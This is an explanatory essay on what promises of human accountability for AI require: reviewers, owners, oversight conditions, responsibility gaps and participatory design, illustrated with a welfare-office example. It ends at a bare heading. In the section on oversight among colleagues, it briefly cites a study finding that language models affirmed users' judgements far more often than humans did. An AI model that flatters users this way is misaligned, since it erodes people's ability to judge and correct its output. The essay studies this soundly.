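# Human accountability and participation in AI deployment: what "humans remain accountable" requires in practice

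## The promise that humans remain accountable

Human accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people answer for what an AI system does. Governments and companies that deploy AI commonly promise to uphold this principle. They also commonly promise that the people affected by the system will have a say.

A welfare office might use software to screen benefit claims. When tax records show more income than a claimant declared, the software recommends stopping the payments. An official opens the file, reads the recommendation and signs, and the claimant gets a letter and no money that month. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar example in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In that example, good software detects that conflicting income records make a claim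 unclear, alerts a person and hands over the case, but this helps the claimant only if that person can act on the case.

Five parties have a part in the letter:

- The claimant is the affected person, meaning someone whose income, liberty, health, work or rights the decision touches, whether or not she ever uses the system.
- The official is the reviewer, who checks the software's outputs and can intervene.
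- The head of the benefits division, say, is the accountable owner: the named person who answers for the application as a whole, including the choice to use it.
- The welfare office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work.
- The company that built the software or put it on the market is the provider.

Promises of accountability tend to confuse the reviewer with the accountable owner. The official sees one claim at a time, so if the software flags seasonal workers far too often, she may never notice. Even if she does, she probably can't change the setting that causes it. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about US federal agencies, focuses on the owner and argues that someone must have the power to suspend the system and must accept responsibility when it fails. The piece has no data to support its argument, but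 the distinction is sound.

### An actor and a forum

The most widely used definition of accountability in this field comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relation between two parties. An actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

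Bovens considered whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of consequences, since some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. He kept it because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information. He chose the softer word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. The pressure can also be indirect, as when an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

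Much of what is called accountability does not meet this standard. Suppose the welfare office publishes a page explaining that it uses automated tools and that staff review every decision. This is transparency rather than accountability, because nobody in particular has received a justification and nobody can reply. If the claimant appeals to a tribunal that can demand reasons and restore the payments, the office is accountable to the tribunal. The same standard applies to records. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to record-keeping around AI, treats logs as supporting accountability when they help someone give an account to a forum.

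The definition also explains why the promise has to be about humans. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) describe a "grammatical illusion" in the phrase "algorithmic accountability", which makes it easy to talk as if algorithms were themselves accountable. Publishing how the software works then seems to be enough. Metcalf and colleagues hold that the people who develop and operate the software must answer for it.

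### Responsibility, blame and liability

A person is responsible for what they brought about or had a duty to look after, even if no one asks them about it. Blame also requires fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in assigning blame to people who cause harm through faulty action. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or repair it, and the law sometimes imposes it on parties who did nothing wrong.

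The three can easily fall on different parties. Suppose a clerk mistyped a wage figure and triggered the flag. The clerk caused the error, perhaps without being careless. The office may be liable for the missing money, and the head of division has to explain to the tribunal why nobody caught the mistake. Cooper and colleagues accept this kind of split, since an organisation or a legislature may designate someone as accountable because of their wealth, their ability to explain or their place in the hierarchy. But they also hold that being blameworthy for harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor.

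Helen Nissenbaum, one of those co-authors, had warned in 1996 that computers erode accountability in four ways. Many people contribute to a system, so nobody can trace the harm to one of them. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. Staff blame the computer. Software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. All four could occur together in the welfare office.

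The first of these, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands, means that a forum must choose whom to hold to account. Bovens describes four strategies: the forum can call on the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Courts and auditors often choose the organisation, so they don't have to find out who did what. Bovens thinks the individual strategy is the fairest for punishment, because it doesn't make people suffer for their rank. With AI, though, a forum that uses it could single out the official who signed, because she is the easiest individual to find, even though she may have contributed least.

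### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most promises use one of three phrases for the human's role. The European Commission adopted all three from its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines as ways to achieve oversight. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision the system makes, as the official does when she signs each claim. A human *on the loop* takes part in designing the system and monitors it while it runs. Here, the software would stop payments by itself while an official watched a dashboard and stepped in when something looked wrong. A human *in command* oversees the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. That person could decide that the office will not use the software on disability claims.

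Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to American naval engineers of the 1950s who worked on missile fire control. These engineers saw the human as a troublesome component, because people change their behaviour in ways that an equation can't capture. Ideally, the operator's task would be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Monitoring for safety was a separate and secondary role. Anderson and Fort conclude that such terms are unfit for ethical use. That seems too strong, since words change meaning, but their survey found around ten different meanings of "in the loop", including being involved in any way at all. A deployer can therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop under almost any arrangement. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the possible set-ups into trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process,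 and involved interaction, and argues that they lead to very different results for safety and for the law.

The phrase "in command" appeared in 2017 in a press release on *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups. Anderson and Fort credit the phrase to the Commission's expert group in 2019. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, came from the workers' side and wanted people to command "if, when and how" AI enters daily life, including which tasks to hand over. So from early on, being in command meant deciding on deployment as well as being able to switch a system off.

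### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that policy writers habitually confuse control with oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens through policy and governance, or after the fact, and mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. In the welfare office, a hard rule that blocks the software from stopping payments to a household with children is control, and a monthly audit of stopped claims is oversight. The audit prevents future harm only if its findings reach someone with enough control to change the rule or switch the software off.

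Both depend on noticing that something has gone wrong. Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure for cases where nothing better exists:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose reviewers look at half of all flagged claims, recognise 60% of the wrong flags among them, and get 80% of those reversed. The office then corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of its wrong flags. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 40%, because half the claims never reach a reviewer and some corrections never go through. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why training the reviewers may not be the best place to start.)

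The EDPS uses "oversight" more broadly, to mean that at least one person actively monitors a system in operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This includes some of what Manheim and Homewood call control, and is closer to how most people use the word. The most important distinction within this broad sense is between nominal and substantive oversight. Oversight is nominal when a human is formally present but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes, and substantive when a human can detect errors and does change outcomes when errors occur.

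The EDPS gives an example of nominal oversight from 2020, when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In a checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should become more formal and robust as the risk to people rises, so a benefits system would need more than the light check that suits a scheduling tool.

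Even substantive oversight does not amount to accountability, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge. A diligent reviewer may catch most errors while nobody answers for the ones she misses. Accountability can also exist without oversight, as when a minister resigns over a system that no one was watching.

### Who makes the promise, and in what words

In Ireland, the state, an employer and a union have all put the promise into words. The Law Society of Ireland's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025) reported new government guidelines for AI in the public sector. In March 2025 the Bank of Ireland agreed with its staff union to keep AI out of employment decisions and to keep human decision-making at the centre of AI processes, according to Partnership on AI's *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections*. A year later the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, launched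 the AI for Care strategy and promised "mandatory human oversight", The Journal reported.

These commitments differ more than their wording suggests. "Mandatory human oversight" requires the health service to have a human involved somewhere, so a nominal reviewer would satisfy it. The bank's commitment on employment is narrower and much easier to check because it rules out a particular use of AI. Unions elsewhere have asked for a similar restriction to apply more broadly. The NZCTU, New Zealand's council of trade unions, holds that "Humans must make all decisions that affect work or workers."

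Pope Leo XIV offered a more demanding version in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI and the human person. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on labour and capital. Leo writes that accountability involves identifying who made a decision, justifying it, monitoring it, challenging it and remedying it. Most of this closely matches Bovens's account. Identifying who decided establishes who the actor is, the actor must justify the decision, and a forum monitors and challenges it.

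The addition of remedy matters because a remedy goes to the person harmed, while Bovens's consequences fall on the actor. The claimant who gets her back payments has a remedy, even if the office carries on as before and nobody faces a consequence. A fine on the office would be a consequence, but it would not by itself repay her.

Kevin Callinan, general secretary of Fórsa, a union with 100,000 members across Ireland's public services, called for "a named, accountable person being in command of every consequential decision", The Irish Times reported. This is stricter than the minister's wording in every part. It is also hard to meet at scale, because the same person must review each decision and have authority over it. The head of the benefits division has that authority but cannot study thousands of files, while the official who does study them controls only her own sign-off. To meet the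 demand, an employer would have to limit AI to a volume of decisions that people with real authority can handle, or give front-line staff far more authority than they usually have. How difficult this is also depends on which decisions count as consequential.

### Why participation belongs to the same question

Callinan also complained at the same meeting that Ireland's Health Service Executive had consulted more than 30 organisations on AI for Care, including patients, but none that represented workers. Fórsa joined other health unions in objecting to the lack of engagement. The union wants employers to negotiate the terms before they deploy the technology.

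Participation is not obviously related to accountability, and Bovens would keep the two apart. Participation lets people give their views before a decision is made, whereas accountability concerns past conduct and involves justification, judgement and consequences, which a consultation lacks. Bovens criticised the European Commission for blurring the two. The distinction is worth keeping because a deployer that consults people extensively may still refuse to explain its conduct later.

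But the same people are on both sides of it. The claimant who might have warned the office about seasonal wages is also owed an explanation when the office stops her money. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Metcalf and colleagues go further, arguing that calling anyone accountable for a system means little if affected people have no formal way to demand changes to it. They also distrust an arrangement between only a regulator and a developer, since the regulator's standards tend to drift towards what suits the developer. They would add the public as a third party that can hold the regulator to account, often through the courts.

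Their example of the difficulty is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested and who sued in 2021 over the force's use of facial recognition. Williams could demand changes because the arrest had injured him personally. People who face the same raised risk of false arrest but have not yet been arrested have no comparable route into court. Participation is one way to give them standing before the harm occurs, provided it amounts to more than a hearing. Bovens himself grants that accountability and participation are hard to separate in practice, because officials who expect hard questions later adjust their plans beforehand.

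### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can establish what the promises would have to mean and whether a deployer is using one word for two things, but not whether any office keeps the promises. Statutes and rulings establish what a deployer must do, and sometimes what a court will accept as a human decision, but daily practice may differ considerably.

Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch, but the reviewers usually know they are in a study, and no claimant loses money. Records from working systems are more realistic but harder to interpret. A reviewer who approves 98% of recommendations may be inattentive or may have excellent software, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Someone has to find out independently which recommendations were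 wrong.

Public inquiries and lawsuits can compel documents and testimony, so they often provide the most complete evidence of who knew what. But they start from disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Cases of participation show what affected people have won and under what conditions, though successes are probably documented more often than failures. Surveys record what people believe and report, and a manager's report that staff check every output doesn't prove that they do. At the Fórsa event, Joe O'Connor, who advises businesses and unions on work practices, cited a survey in which 76% of leaders thought their staff were enthusiastic about AI. The Irish Times reported him as saying that the true share was 31%.

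## What a person needs in order to answer for an AI-assisted decision

It would be unfair to blame the official who signed the claimant's letter, or the head of division who brought in the software, unless each had some control over the outcome and some idea of what they were doing. Control and knowledge are long-standing conditions of moral responsibility, but AI makes them harder to meet because people can start a system, or approve its output, without being able to predict or explain what it does.

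### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on control. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

Machines that keep learning while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs the company money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have foreseen this delay. The engineers could not have removed all such errors either, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody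 had enough control to deserve the blame. Society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example, in a footnote, is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. The clinics need the software because they have no expert, and if an expert were available for every machine, the machines would be unnecessary. He adds that supervision also fails when a machine has information that its operator lacks, or works too fast to follow.

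Matthias's argument works better for single outputs than for the decision to use the machine. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance as no help with responsibility, since it can't rule out errors. That seems too quick, because a head of division who knows that one flag in ten is wrong knows that some claimants will lose money by mistake, even without knowing which ones, and can arrange safeguards or decline to use the software. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. Since liability doesn't always require fault, a claimant may still be compensated when there is a responsibility gap, even though no one can fairly be blamed.

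### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can remain responsible for a system they don't steer from moment to moment. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" had become a popular demand that nobody had defined in detail. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

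Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on familiar cases therefore don't establish tracking. The welfare office wants its software to find undeclared income. If the software also flags people who earn irregularly but declare everything, it is responding to irregular income instead, and a trial in a town with few seasonal workers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

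Tracing requires that a system's conduct lead back to at least one designer or user who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. A drunk driver, for example, can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves no way to prevent an accident. The pilot may be responsible for failing to check the system before the flight. But a pilot who did check, and who reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors, is not responsible, and responsibility may then trace back to those engineers and inspectors. Users have a duty to find out in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make it possible for users to find out.

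This shifts attention from the moment of harm to earlier choices about design, training and deployment, where people often did have control. Matthias's operator still can't predict each output, and a badly designed system will fail one or both tests, leaving the gap in place. The tracking test also doesn't settle whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so an agency intent on cutting payments could pass.

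Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons often don't determine a single best option, even when a system has identified all the relevant reasons. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equal. A welfare office faces a similar choice when it weighs prompt payment against recovering overpayments. If the reasons don't settle how to balance these aims, someone has to decide, and a forum needs to know who did.

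Kozlovski also discusses a thought experiment about Herbert, a human resources executive with the final say on hiring. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because accredited software advised it. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to think it isn't and can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not to blame, because he didn't know he was discriminating. Herbert also can't explain the discrimination, and has in effect become a messenger who delivers the software's verdict. He can still explain why he trusted the software, and a tribunal could reasonably ask him to. The tribunal would have to question whoever chose, accredited or built the software about the bias itself.

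The company couldn't solve this by declaring Herbert responsible. Kozlovski makes the same point about the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not satisfy tracing. The responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) turns these ideas into a test for the individual reviewer. It assumes that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and holds that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose the claimant picks fruit from June to September and declared her wages correctly, but the software has flagged her, and the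 official now has her file open.

Causal power means that the official can affect the outcome. A button marked "reject recommendation" is not enough if it has no effect on the payment system, or if the software flags the claim again overnight. Sterz and colleagues call such buttons "pseudo-options". The power a reviewer needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider.

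She has epistemic access if she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. She can't learn from a risk score alone that the claimant picks fruit. She needs the payslips, some knowledge of how seasonal work is paid, and an idea of what the software tends to get wrong. She doesn't need to understand perfectly how the software works.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles, so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. An official who has read 200 nearly identical files may be in much the same state, through no fault of her own.

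Fitting intentions are the hardest to check from outside. The official must want to prevent wrongful stoppages, but if her manager rewards her for closing files or recovering money, saving the fruit picker's payments counts against her. Demands for accountability can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation stand if she doubts she can justify overriding it.

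On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. To be effective, a reviewer needs all three and fitting intentions. A racist overseer who deliberately marks down applicants of colour is fully responsible but ineffective. An official who couldn't see an error because she lacked the payslips is neither effective nor responsible for that error, although she may be responsible for something else, such as certifying that she had checked. More than one person can meet the conditions, so the official and her employer may share responsibility.

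The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. This limits their use as a pass-or-fail test, but a deployer can still use them to find what is missing. People also seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who lacked a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had a choice. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

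### 300 cases in 450 minutes

Time affects nearly all of this, and it is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose the official has a working day of 450 minutes and the software sends her 300 flagged claims:

450 minutes ÷ 300 claims = 1.5 minutes per claim

If a reviewer takes ten minutes to open the payslips, compare them with the tax record and write a reason, the day's 300 claims will take 50 hours. One reviewer working a seven-and-a-half-hour day would finish 45 of them, so reviewing them all would take nearly seven reviewers.

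Reviewers cannot close a gap of that size by being more diligent. The office can hire six more people, but this may use up the savings that justified the software, much as Matthias predicts in a footnote. It can make the software flag fewer claims, or it can send only some of them to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method for the last option. The software gives a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This leaves the reviewer more time for doubtful cases, but some of the single answers will be wrong and nobody will look at them.

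Extra staff help only if they can recognise the error. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for human fallibility but not for a lack of understanding. Seven officials without the fruit picker's payslips would approve the flag as readily as one official would.

The calculation also matters for tracing, because the official didn't set the caseload. Whoever decided that one person would review 300 claims a day made the choice that corresponds to the driver's decision to drink, if they knew or should have known how long a proper check takes.

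### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object to the language of loops because it describes a person's position rather than what they cause. They classify human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could take effect, the person is a gate, which is how they define "in the loop". If the decision would go ahead but the person could stop or change it, the person is a switch, or "on the loop". The official who must sign each claim is a gate, while one who watches a dashboard and can intervene is a switch.

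One person can approve some of an AI system's actions and override others. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person might adjust the braking settings beforehand.

A well-prepared switch can protect claimants better than a gate who rubber-stamps, even though nothing happens without the gate's approval. An official who clicks "approve" on every claim is necessary to the process but adds nothing to its quality, so she does not oversee its decisions. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring this kind of capacity.

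This is partly a matter of definition, because an official who reads each file properly before signing does catch errors. Baum and Laux would say that she holds two roles at once, and they warn that the roles conflict, because keeping the process moving can make her lose the distance she needs to judge it. Gates also have an advantage that is easy to miss in the comparison. If the official is ill or overwhelmed, a gate keeps the claimant's payments running, while a switch lets them stop. For decisions that take something away from people, that is a good reason to keep the gate and give the official more time.

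Baum and Laux also ask whether the human could have reached the same judgement without the machine. They imagine an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its model of risk has shaped her own. She can still override an alarm, but she is no longer a fully independent check on it.

Both arrangements work less well for AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little instruction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved each message, but she would miss harm that builds up gradually if she looked only at overall patterns. The paper proposes that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect what the agent did, and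 revise the rules for the next round.

Baum and colleagues also answer Matthias directly. They say the research leader owes an account of what the agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability", and like accountability, it doesn't depend on blame. Whether it is fair probably depends on how real the opportunity was. A research leader who wrote the rules had one, but an employee whose manager installed the agent on her computer may not have.

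### Three layers of oversight

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by spreading oversight across an organisation. Its framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the paper's hospital example, the task layer contains the job of finding a bleed in a head scan, the AI tool that highlights suspect regions, the radiologists who use it and the clinical rules they follow. The oversight layer contains the people who oversee all of this, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, as well as their software, allotted time and lines of communication.

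Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. The welfare examples here are analogous to their hospital ones.

| Oversight | In a hospital | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report | The official reverses the flag on the fruit picker's claim |
| Systemic | A system designer sees performance drift across many cases and retrains the model | An analyst finds that the software flags seasonal workers too often and changes the setting |
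| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A legal officer finds that the flags breach benefit rules and orders a correction |

In each part, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. The links between the parts matter as much as the parts. If the official can report that she has seen six flagged fruit pickers this week, the analyst has something to investigate. Without that channel, she can only reverse the flags one at a time.

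Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This is useful evidence that the template exposes confusion on paper, but it doesn't show that organisations cause less harm after filling it in, which is Gaube and colleagues' own standard for effective oversight.

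### When the reviewer takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper on "moral crumple zones", M. C. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that individual overseers may become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. The official who signed the letter could easily be blamed in this way.

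If Elish is right, adding a reviewer can make accountability worse, because it gives a forum someone to punish and a reason to stop asking questions. The official has a defence under the accounts of responsibility above. If she had 90 seconds and no payslips, she lacked epistemic access, so on Sterz and colleagues' account she was not responsible for the mistake. Responsibility then traces back to whoever set the caseload and withheld the documents.

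That defence is philosophically sound, but someone has to be willing to hear it. An employer conducting its own inquiry has an interest in finding that an official was careless. The official also needs evidence of how much time she had, what she could see and what happened to her earlier overrides, and the employer usually holds those records. The defence shouldn't excuse everything, because reviewers also have a duty to check whether a system lets them do their job properly. An official who knows that 90 seconds is too short therefore has some reason to say so, though how much anyone can expect of her depends on whether she can complain safely.

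### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies that require human oversight examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which restrict fully automated decisions or call for human discretion. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green objects that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them, and that a human reviewer can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can keep using software it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the official who reviews the output. Green wants institutions to take on more of the oversight, and to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

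Organisations often buy AI because they expect it to outperform people, and then appoint the same people to catch its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues also note this irony.

Defenders of oversight concede much of this. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but warns that in its present form it may remain an illusion of control. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that organisations can keep nominal oversight while losing the ability to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings. They add that legislators already require effective oversight, so someone needs to define it.

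The force of Green's objection depends on what the agency would do without the reviewer. If it would drop the software, the oversight requirement has allowed a harmful system into use, and the objection is decisive. If it would run the software with nobody watching, even a hurried official may protect a few claimants from its errors, unless the agency skips other safeguards, such as testing, because she is there. Conceptual argument can't settle which case is more common. But Green's demand for evidence first is compatible with the four conditions, which tell an agency what to look for before it starts. The agency could then test the official on planted errors, giving her the 90 seconds per file she would have in practice.

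### Oversight among colleagues

Nearly all of these accounts treat the ability to oversee as something an individual has or lacks. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that it depends on relationships. Professionals develop their expertise by working with others, so their ability to question a system also grows or declines with those working relationships. Two officials who compare notes over lunch may spot the problem with seasonal workers months before either would alone.

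Banks expects AI to weaken these exchanges. A numerical score looks certain, so an official may see less need to ask a colleague. People who grow used to agreeable software may also become less tolerant of criticism. For the second point, Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. The study looked at conversations with chatbots, so applying its finding to officials who review benefit flags is a guess, though a reasonable one.

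This view is compatible with the four conditions, since colleagues are one of the main sources of epistemic access, but it changes what an employer should pay for. Seven reviewers who work separately, each with their own target, could know little more than one. If they spent an hour a week discussing odd cases with a developer, they might find errors that no single file would reveal. Banks extends the argument to relationships with the people the decisions affect. If someone asked the fruit picker before her payments stopped, she could explain in a sentence why her income jumps in June.

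## What makes participation more than consultation

Asking the fruit picker about her own file gives her no say in whether the office uses the software, what it flags as suspicious or when someone should switch it off. Participation means taking part in decisions like these, but organisations also use the word for much weaker arrangements. People were arguing about the difference long before AI.

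### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the classic account from American city planning, ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods, and took many of her examples from it.

| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's label |
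|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold most of the seats, or a veto | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | They negotiate a share of the decisions, which neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | They get a few seats, and officials can outvote them | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | They give opinions | Tokenism |
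| 3. Informing | They receive information | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Experts try to "cure" them of their supposed faults | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | They sit on committees that exist to win their support | Non-participation |

At a consultation in New Haven, officials asked residents who had played no part in drafting the plan to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic. In Philadelphia, the city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened to protest, got a couple of weeks to read it, and rewrote the section on their own role. The residents' organisation ended up with five of eleven seats on the policy committee, over $20,000 a month for staff and expenses, and the right to hold up plans until it had settled its differences with the city. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to any significant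 degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to do so.

Consultation can still improve a plan. Planners in Denver thought residents needed consumer education, because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. But the planners were free to ignore what the residents said. Arnstein calls consultation on its own a "window-dressing ritual" because it gives people no assurance that their views will count.

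### Unions and cardboard computers

In Scandinavia, the argument over participation began in the workplace. In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard on how its members could influence the computers being introduced in their workplaces. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe it as Norway's first major research project run by a union without employers. The project led to a national agreement on unions' rights in the design and deployment of new technology, according to Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*. It also produced textbooks and training courses, without which workers would have found it hard to use such rights.

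In a later project, UTOPIA, which began in 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and a group of researchers set out to design software for laying out newspaper pages. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the graphic workers, so the team built mock-ups, with a cardboard box as the laser printer and projected slides as the screen. These let workers and designers act out jobs on machines that didn't yet exist (Göransdotter, 2024). Such methods became known as participatory design.

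Participation can also favour some workers over others. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, argue that UTOPIA served one skilled craft at the expense of women and unskilled men. The typists who keyed in journalists' copy were women whose jobs depended on journalists not having computers, and they found little sign of the typists' interests in the work agreements the project approved. The software never went into regular use, because the supplier ran short of money. Bjerknes and Bratteteig conclude that a good design process does nothing for workplace democracy unless the organisation is willing to put the result into practice.

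### Four tests

Four questions recur in these histories and in recent work on AI:

- Do people join early enough to change the plan, or to reject it?
- What can they decide, as opposed to comment on?
- Does someone pay them for their time and give them information they can use, including advice from experts they trust?
- Must the organisation show what their input changed?

Suppose the welfare office wants to extend its software to disability benefits, to flag people for reassessment, and consults claimants in a way that fails all four tests. The office signs the contract in March. In June it invites twelve claimants to an unpaid evening meeting, where the provider shows slides and asks for comments on the wording of the letter. One woman points out that her illness comes and goes, so a single good month would make her look recovered. An official writes this down. The software starts on schedule,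 and she never learns whether anyone acted on her comment.

Now consider an arrangement that passes. The office approaches disability organisations before it looks for a provider, and they choose most members of a panel that can reject the software, rule out particular data or pause the system later. The office pays members by the hour and funds an analyst of their choice. It must also publish a reply to each recommendation, with test results. The same woman makes the same point. The analyst checks old files and finds that the software would wrongly flag many people with fluctuating conditions, so the panel forbids flags based on a single month. The office publishes the new rule and tests every update against those files.

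The tests don't determine how much power is enough. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) describe a range from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process, and they don't treat ownership as the right goal for every project. A tool that books meeting rooms hardly needs a panel with a veto, but the case for one is much stronger when a tool can stop someone's income.

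### Participation-washing

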